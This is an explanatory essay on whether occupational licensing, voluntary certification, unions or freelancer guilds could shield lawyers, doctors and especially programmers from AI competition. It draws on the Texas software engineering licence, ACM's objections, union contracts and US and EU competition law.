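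This effect may not carry over to AI. Like the German master's certificate, the licences in the study protected workers from competition from other people, and many licensing laws do not make clear whether they apply to software. Employers also expect a recession to end, so they may keep staff who would be hard to rehire. They have less reason to do so if a machine has permanently taken over the work.

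Researchers could use the new therapy laws for a better test by comparing therapists' employment in the seven states with bans and in states without them, before and after the laws took effect. They would need to check whether use of chatbots for emotional support fell in the states with bans, because if it did not, the comparison would measure the effect of laws that clients had ignored.

### When clients ask a chatbot directly

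Professional rules mostly control who may sell a service, and they seldom stop people from doing the work for themselves. A profession is safer from chatbots when the client eventually needs something that only a licensed person can provide.

| What the client wants | Whether a licensed person is still needed | What a chatbot can provide |
|---|---|---|
| To pursue an American civil case | Not if the client goes to court alone | Advice and drafts of the filings |
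| A prescription medicine | Yes, outside exceptions such as Utah's trial | Advice, but not the medicine |
| New prescription glasses | Yes, for the prescription | General information about eyesight |
| To talk through a personal problem | No | The whole conversation, though some states forbid companies to sell it as therapy |

Litigants have begun to use this freedom. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by Americans without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The studies also do not show how many of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and many probably could not have afforded one.

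AI companies' rules have not prevented such use. OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's filings show how easily a user can ignore that rule.

Clients who bypass a profession also take risks that a licence is meant to reduce. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If courts hold AI companies liable in such cases, the companies may make their chatbots refuse more questions or send users to a doctor. These lawsuits could then protect doctors' work more effectively than a licensing board that has to find each breach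 itself.

Using AI in place of a professional does not always reduce the demand for professionals. Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers, but Nippon needed lawyers to deal with more than 60 filings. In Britain, the former lord chancellor Robert Buckland has urged judges to make people who bring "AI slop" cases without a lawyer pay more of the costs, Carolino reports. If judges did so, fewer people would go to court with only a chatbot, and lawyers would lose some of the work of answering them.

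## Whether software work could be governed by a guild

Lawyers and doctors hold a legal monopoly on their work, which chatbots threaten. Programmers in most countries never had such a monopoly, although American engineers and computer scientists argued for years about whether to create one.

Steve McConnell, who wrote several popular programming manuals, called for a licensed profession in his book *After the Gold Rush* (1999). In their article "Professional Software Engineering" (1999), McConnell and Tripp complained that most teams practised "code-and-fix" programming, in which they started with a general idea, wrote a little code, ran it and changed it until it worked. McConnell and Tripp thought this cost more and produced worse software than methods that leading organisations had used for decades. They wanted programmers to have accredited degrees, supervised practice, exams and a code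 of ethics, as doctors and accountants do, along with a voluntary certificate, a compulsory licence or both.

In a review of the book, *After the Gold Rush*, Tegethoff (2003) was most persuaded by its point that hairdressers face stricter licensing than programmers, even though software controls air traffic. Friedman had used barbers to argue instead that states license far too many occupations.

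### The Texas licence

Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school killed about 300 people. In June 1998 its Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a separate branch. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) sets out the rules, which Speed had helped to administer as the board's executive director.

An applicant needed a suitable degree, at least 16 years of engineering experience and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers. An accredited engineering degree reduced the 16 years to 12. The board also planned an exam that would reduce the experience requirement by another eight years, but nobody had written it yet.

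The licence covered software for engineered systems, such as power systems, mechanical devices and the computers built into other machines. Anyone could still write software for banks and other businesses, because that work did not require an engineering education. The board called it "code writing" and objected only if someone sold it as engineering.

Full-time employees were exempt if they worked only on their employer's facilities or products and did not call themselves engineers outside the company. A consultant therefore needed a licence to write control software for a lift manufacturer, but the manufacturer's own staff did not. According to Speed, these exempt employees were the largest class of engineers in the country.

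Two versions of *S.B. No. 1353*, a 1999 Texas Senate bill, would have weakened the scheme. The earlier version, by Barrientos, would have exempted everyone already practising software engineering when regulation began. A later version, by Barrientos and Moncrief, would have stopped the board from issuing separate software licences until it had carried out an advisory committee's recommendations. The board was still offering the licence that autumn.

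Few programmers noticed the rules. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, which two professors wrote four years after the rules took effect, reports that licensing had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it, and the only effect they mention at Rice is that the university renamed its software engineering course "software construction". The professors had been sceptical of licensing from the start, but their account is credible because the rules exempted employees.

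### Why computer scientists objected

The Texas board had asked the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for help with its exam. In May 1999 ACM's governing council declared that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable.

*Not Now, Not Like This*, an article defending the decision, reports that the Texas board told an ACM panel it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could do this, because programming had no equivalent of the building codes that engineers check designs against. It also pointed out that the Texas scheme did not cover the employees who wrote most safety-critical software. Some council members suspected that engineering bodies, which get part of their income from licence fees, saw programmers as a source of growth.

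In June 2000 ACM withdrew from the committee through which the two societies had been working to establish a software profession, because it thought the committee had become too focused on licensing. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, add the practical objection that the only licence legally available was a general engineering one, which required candidates to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics that most programmers never use.

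ACM set a very high standard when it asked for a test that would guarantee safe software. No medical exam guarantees safe doctors, and licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths when medical knowledge was far from complete. ACM's point about employees is harder to answer, because a safety licence that exempts the manufacturer's own staff leaves out most of the people whose mistakes could kill someone.

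The Professional Engineer (PE) exam in software engineering was first offered in 2013. Ten state licensing boards had asked for it, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Its developers included the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and the National Society of Professional Engineers, as NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, counted only 81 candidates in the first five sittings, and 19 people registered for April 2018, when the United States had more than a million software developers. The council dropped the exam after April 2019.

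### Canada's protected title

Canadian provinces reserve the title "engineer" for members of their engineering associations. British Columbia and Ontario began licensing software engineers in 1999. Ontario's association said the Y2K problem, a fault in how older programs stored dates, had shown the need for regulation. Candidates without an accredited engineering degree could qualify by passing exams or proving extra experience.

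The associations have put much of their effort into controlling the use of the word "engineer". In the late 1990s, two of them sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty. Alberta's association later asked a court to stop the software company Jobber from calling staff software engineers, but lost in November 2023. The province then changed its law to allow the title.

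Even a strictly enforced restriction on the title "engineer" does not stop unlicensed people from doing the work, since a company can call them developers. In the United States, such a restriction may also fail in court. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* still defines an engineer as someone with a licence, but in 2018 a federal judge struck down Oregon's restriction on the word as a violation of free speech. Oregon's board had fined a man who called himself an engineer while criticising the timing of traffic lights.

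Programming stayed open for several reasons. Employers did not need licensed staff, and the Rice professors point out that independent programmers mostly sell to companies, which can judge their work better than a homeowner can judge a structural engineer's. Demand for programmers was also growing quickly, so few of them needed protection. That has begun to change, at least for young applicants.

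### A licence to approve safety-critical software

Jonathan Bellack, who writes a newsletter about technology companies, revived McConnell's proposal in October 2026. In a series on licensing that ended with *Sampling the squirrelburger* (Bellack, 2026), he says the proposal should have had more influence. *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (Bellack, 2026) develops McConnell's comparison between programmers and architects. Bellack expects software engineers to design systems that AI agents build, just as architects design buildings that others construct.

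Programmers used to start learning with small tasks, such as fixing bugs. Bellack thinks software engineers could instead learn to write specifications for agents and check the results, much as architects learn their profession without laying bricks. A friend of his who runs an architecture practice in Philadelphia told him that junior architects begin with analysis and visualisation, and that licensed colleagues gradually let them work on the detailed plans. Getting a licence usually takes more than ten years from the start of university.

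The friend also said that junior architects cost their firm more than they earn it for the first few years. In software, a licence would give trainees a reason to want supervised experience, and if licensed engineers became scarce, companies would have a reason to train more. But a licence alone would not make a company accept the early loss, because each company could still wait for a rival to do the training.

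To work better than the Texas scheme, a new licence would need to cover employees as well as consultants. The computer scientist David Parnas has argued that people who create certain types of software should be required to hold a licence. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, says the law would have to establish a licensing authority and specify what a licensed developer must be able to do.

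One version would forbid a company to release listed software, such as the code in a pacemaker or a car's brakes, until a licensed engineer had approved it. The regulator that already approves the product could enforce the rule by refusing any product without an engineer's signature, so the rule would apply no matter who wrote the code or where. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration appoints individual engineers who can approve technical work, including software, on its behalf.

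The rule could benefit the public even if it helped few programmers. Suppose a country has a million programmers, 50,000 of whom work on listed software, and the rule preserves one in five of those jobs. It would protect 10,000 people, or 1% of the occupation, most of them senior.

Tegethoff raises the further problem that business managers often make the decisions that lower quality. Programmers may know that a deadline is too short but have no power to move it. A licensed engineer who can safely refuse to sign has some of that power.

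### Certificates

A voluntary certificate would forbid only false claims to hold it, and it would help holders find work only if employers asked for it.

In Britain, software engineers had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade by 1999, but few had applied. According to Trevor Burridge, a consultant who contributed a short account to Speed's article, employers did not mention the title in job advertisements because few applicants held it, and programmers did not apply for it because no job required it. The IEEE Computer Society offered an American certificate for experienced developers from the early 2000s and withdrew it at the end of 2014.

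A new certificate would also have to stand out from many others. *Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off* (Butrymowicz, 2026) reports that Americans can choose from more than a million licenses, badges and certificates, and describes a technology boot camp that invented its own cybersecurity credentials.

A large customer can make a voluntary qualification compulsory for its own work. The US Department of Defense does this by requiring many of its cybersecurity staff and contractors to hold approved certificates. If governments or insurers required certified reviewers for AI-generated code, programmers would have a reason to qualify. Certification would protect them only on contracts that required it, and a customer could drop the requirement if it came to trust an automated check.

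### What unions of technical workers have won

A union contract can restrict an employer directly, without a legal definition of programming. Few American programmers work under a union contract, but the number is growing.

In May 2026, 2,100 technology staff at the University of California voted to join the union University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE). Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) calls this the largest effort to organise technology workers in American labour history. Members cited the layoff protections in UPTE's latest contract with the university, which also covers research and health workers.

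Max Belasco, who manages technology at the university's law school in Los Angeles, told Jacobin how he lost such protections. He held a union post and had developed new skills in online teaching during the pandemic. The university created a non-union title for that work and invited him to apply, describing the move as a promotion. He accepted, and says he lost raises and paid more for health insurance. An employer that introduces AI could do the same on a larger scale by giving the people who supervise agents a new non-union title. The 2026 vote partly closes this gap.

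The New York Times Tech Guild is a union that represents about 600 software engineers, designers, data analysts and product managers. They went on strike for a week in November 2024, starting the day before the presidential election, but the newspaper stayed online. The contract they won the following month guarantees raises of up to 8.25%, extra pay for on-call work and protection from dismissal without just cause. That protection usually limits dismissals for poor work or misconduct. It seldom prevents layoffs when an employer needs fewer people, so it would do little to protect a programmer whose work an AI agent had taken over.

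About 300 game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, won a clause on AI in December 2023. Microsoft has to tell their union, the Communications Workers of America, when AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. Their first full contract, in 2025, also raised pay by 13.5%.

These terms are weaker than the screenwriters' rule that a studio must pay for a new script even if it supplies an AI draft. None reserves programming for people. The unions also do not choose whom the employer hires, so they lack a craft guild's most basic power. They protect people who already work for one employer, and help newcomers only if that employer keeps hiring.

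Other groups have not yet begun bargaining. The Dutch branch of the Tech Workers Coalition advises its supporters on how to avoid exploitation when AI makes them more productive. Tech Workers Coalition's *AI coding manifesto, flatlining wages, and more* (2026) also announces a manifesto on using coding agents responsibly and a meeting to discuss a code of ethics, but neither these efforts nor the advice binds employers.

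German law gives works councils, which employees elect, a say over technology that can monitor staff. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council stop a company's employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it through a web browser with their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did, and the court found that the council had no say over this use.

### Guilds for freelancers

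Freelance programmers move between clients, so a contract with one employer would not help them much. *Flexible Work Arrangements and 21st Century Worker's Guilds* (Laubacher and Malone, 1997) proposed independent organisations that would give such people a stable home between jobs. The proposal drew on the mutual aid that medieval guilds offered, such as loans, schooling and support for members' families.

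Malone and Laubacher (2000), in *Rebirth of the guild*, suggested that modern guilds could provide health insurance, pensions, training and companionship. Members would also pay the guild part of their income in good times in return for a guaranteed minimum income in bad times. Malone and Laubacher thought this would work better than ordinary unemployment insurance in one respect, because members would have a reason to help each other find work and to pressure anyone who was not trying.

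Several guilds would compete for the same workers, and none would have a monopoly, forbid anyone to do the work, or set prices. They would therefore hardly count as guilds under the definition of guild-style governance.

Parts of a guild system for software work exist. Working Today, a New York organisation that later became the Freelancers Union, sold low-cost health insurance to freelance technology workers. The magazine Comment described it as an example of how guilds could fill gaps that companies had left in benefits.

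An income guarantee is harder to provide when AI affects everyone at once. Suppose a guild has 1,000 members who normally earn $100,000 a year, and it promises $50,000 to anyone without work.

| Members without work | Cost of the guarantee | Share of income the others must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.5 million | 2.6% |
| 100 | $5 million | 5.6% |
| 500 | $25 million | 50% |

The guild could manage the first two cases. In the last, members with work would do better to leave, and they could, because membership is voluntary. Unlike a government, a guild of programmers cannot spread such a loss over many occupations.

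*Rigid work models won't survive AI. Here's what will* (Monahan and Levit, 2025) proposes a commercial "skills-driven guild" that would train freelancers, verify their skills and match them with clients. Large companies might pay for it in return for preferred access to members. Monahan runs the research institute of Upwork, a freelance marketplace that the article presents as an early form of such a guild. A guild that depends on its members' customers for money is unlikely to bargain hard with those customers.

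The Roosevelt Institute (2026) rejects the premise, arguing that people turn to freelance work because ordinary jobs have become worse, and that the answer is to improve those jobs. Freelancers also have less power than the best-known entertainment unions. Fortune (2017) pointed out that studios struggle to replace talented actors and writers, while employers of many independent workers can easily find someone else. Programmers used to be closer to the actors, but AI agents may be making them easier to replace.

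The four designs differ most in what they would stop an employer from doing.

| Design | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | Whom it would protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with sign-off | Releasing listed software without a licensed engineer's approval | Product regulators, a licensing board and courts | The public and a small number of senior engineers |
| Voluntary certification | False claims to the title | The certifying body | Certificate holders, if customers ask for the certificate |
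| Union contract | Whatever the employer agrees to give up | The union, arbitrators and courts | Employees the contract covers |
| Mutual-aid association | Nothing | The association, under its own rules | Paying members, against short periods without work |

### What competition law allows

In the United States, programmers who tried to control prices as craft guilds did would be subject to the Sherman Act of 1890, a competition law that forbids agreements restraining trade. Three Supreme Court cases show how far the act applies to professions.

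In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house needed a lawyer to examine the title. The county bar association had published a list of minimum fees. The couple wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the list. The lawyers argued that competition law did not apply to learned professions. The court disagreed and held that the list was illegal price-fixing.

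The National Society of Professional Engineers had a subtler rule in its code of ethics, which prevented competitive bidding by forbidding members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the court held that a profession cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An association of programmers that banned members from offering cheap AI-generated code would probably lose in court if it made the same argument.

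The third case concerned North Carolina's dental board, a public body on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats. After dentists complained about cheap teeth-whitening services, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop. In 2015 the court held that a board controlled by members of the occupation is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. A board of practising software engineers would need the same supervision to order an AI company out of the market without risking liability under competition law.

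A legislature can still reserve work for licence holders if it writes the rule itself. Programmers could therefore gain a guild's powers from a state, but not by agreement among themselves.

Employees have much more freedom. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not an article of commerce, and later laws and rulings let employees join together to bargain and strike over pay. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the court held that a union can lose its antitrust exemption by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors. A programmers' union therefore could not safely agree with large software companies to drive out a smaller rival that used more AI.

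Contractors risk prosecution if they bargain together. In 1983 a group of Washington lawyers refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court later ruled that this was illegal price-fixing, because the lawyers were independent businesses. But in 2022 a federal appeals court protected Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race until their pay was raised. The jockeys were also contractors, but they were selling only their labour. A freelance programmer who works alone also sells only labour, but the ruling does not bind courts in most of the country.

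The European Commission's 2022 guidelines cover self-employed people who have no employees and rely mainly on their own labour. They may bargain collectively over working conditions if they earn at least half their work income from one client, work alongside a client's employees or find work through a digital platform. A developer with four equal clients fails the income test. However, the Commission has said it will not act against collective agreements with a client that has at least ten staff or yearly turnover above €2 million. The guidelines do not protect a guild that imposes minimum fees on everyone, and they do not bind national courts.

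Competition law can also help programmers. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's staff, which would have held down pay.

### Work that moves abroad or to the user

India's technology industry employs more than five million people, many of whom write software for foreign companies. An American law that reserved ordinary programming for licensed Americans would give employers another reason to buy programming from India. Public employers can move work too, as the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco did in 2017 when it laid off about 50 permanent technology staff and gave much of their work to an Indian contractor. A union contract can restrict outsourcing, but only by the employer that signs it.

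A sign-off rule avoids much of this problem but still needs protection against fraud. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has warned of a sharp rise in reports of engineers' seals being forged on work sold through freelance websites, sometimes by people outside the country. A regulator could require a digital signature and check it against the register of licence holders, but a private customer might not make the same check.

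Defining the work that the law would reserve is also hard. Someone who writes a spreadsheet formula is programming, and so arguably is someone who describes an app to an AI agent. One possible boundary is the one that NSPE, the engineers' society, draws between coders, who turn given requirements into code, and software engineers, who design the system. Texas drew a similar line when it left "code writing" open. AI agents have made this boundary less useful to most programmers, because the work it leaves unprotected is what agents do best.

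The law could instead define the task by the harm a failure would cause. A rule could cover all software that controls a ventilator, whether or not a person wrote the code. This is workable because product regulators already make such distinctions, but it leaves out the business software that most programmers work on.

Customers can now build some of that software themselves. *The New Coding Orders* (Velitchkov, 2026) describes people who had never written code using AI to make apps for their own needs. Requiring a licence to sell programming would not stop them, just as licensing lawyers does not stop people from representing themselves. A ban on private programming would be very hard to enforce and, in the United States, would probably violate free speech protections, since courts have treated computer code as a form of expression.

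Velitchkov gives programmers some reason for hope. An experienced developer can continue by hand when the AI fails, while most new users depend on it completely. Some of these users will need help when an app loses their data or has to connect to another system. This would create demand for programmers without any restriction on who may do the work, though probably for fewer programmers than it would have taken to write the apps.

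### Whether programmers would join

Many programmers do not want a licence. McConnell's company wrote as if official certification was sure to reach Washington State, and *On Certification of Programmers* (2000), a post on the programming blog Joel on Software, replied "Yikes". Tom DeMarco, a well-known writer on software, compared licensing to a Soviet bureaucracy. The exam drew only 81 candidates, which suggests that these opinions were not unusual, although few people would sit an exam that their job did not require, whatever they thought of licensing.

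Programmers formed these views while companies were competing to hire them. According to Bellack, technology companies had laid off almost 200,000 people by late October 2026, and Microsoft had just offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce. He attributes the cuts to both AI coding and the cost of AI infrastructure. The vote at the University of California suggests that workers who fear for their jobs may see more value in a body that can protect them.

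Software workers' interests would still differ. People already in the occupation might support a licence that exempted them, as the 1999 Texas bill would have done, at the expense of young applicants. Programmers who are self-taught or have foreign degrees might also no longer be allowed to work. A union has less of this conflict because it can accept everyone the employer hires, but for the same reason it cannot raise pay by keeping people out.

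### Whether AI researchers are different

The researchers who build the leading AI models seem better placed than other programmers. There are only a few thousand of them, and the few companies that employ them compete fiercely for them. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. The employees had shown that they could defeat their board, though they did so to restore a manager, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

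Researchers have used this power for aims other than their own pay. New Labor Forum describes how Google engineers were angry in 2018 to learn that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Employees had no contract that would have let them enforce the promise, and American law requires companies to bargain over pay and working conditions but generally not over what they sell. In 2025 about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London tried to join a union, partly out of concern about military work.

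*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring a licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. The engineers would agree on technical and ethical standards and police themselves, which would move control over the design of AI systems from companies to engineers. Sharma argues that governments lack the expertise to set and enforce such standards alone and that lawsuits have seldom succeeded.

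Such a licence would be easier to enforce than one for ordinary programming, because a regulator would have few companies to inspect. ACM's objection still applies, since there is no agreed test of who can build a safe model. Under the North Carolina ruling, state officials would also have to supervise any board that the engineers controlled. A national licence would not bind laboratories in other countries, although a government could ban domestic sales of their products.

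Sharma aims to protect the public, and the licence might do little to protect researchers' jobs. Many researchers own shares in their employers, so they may gain from automation that eliminates their colleagues' jobs. Researchers' power also depends on how hard they are to replace. AI models still fall short of good human researchers on open-ended work, but if they catch up, a company could continue its research during a strike, much as New York's newspapers learned to publish without their printers.
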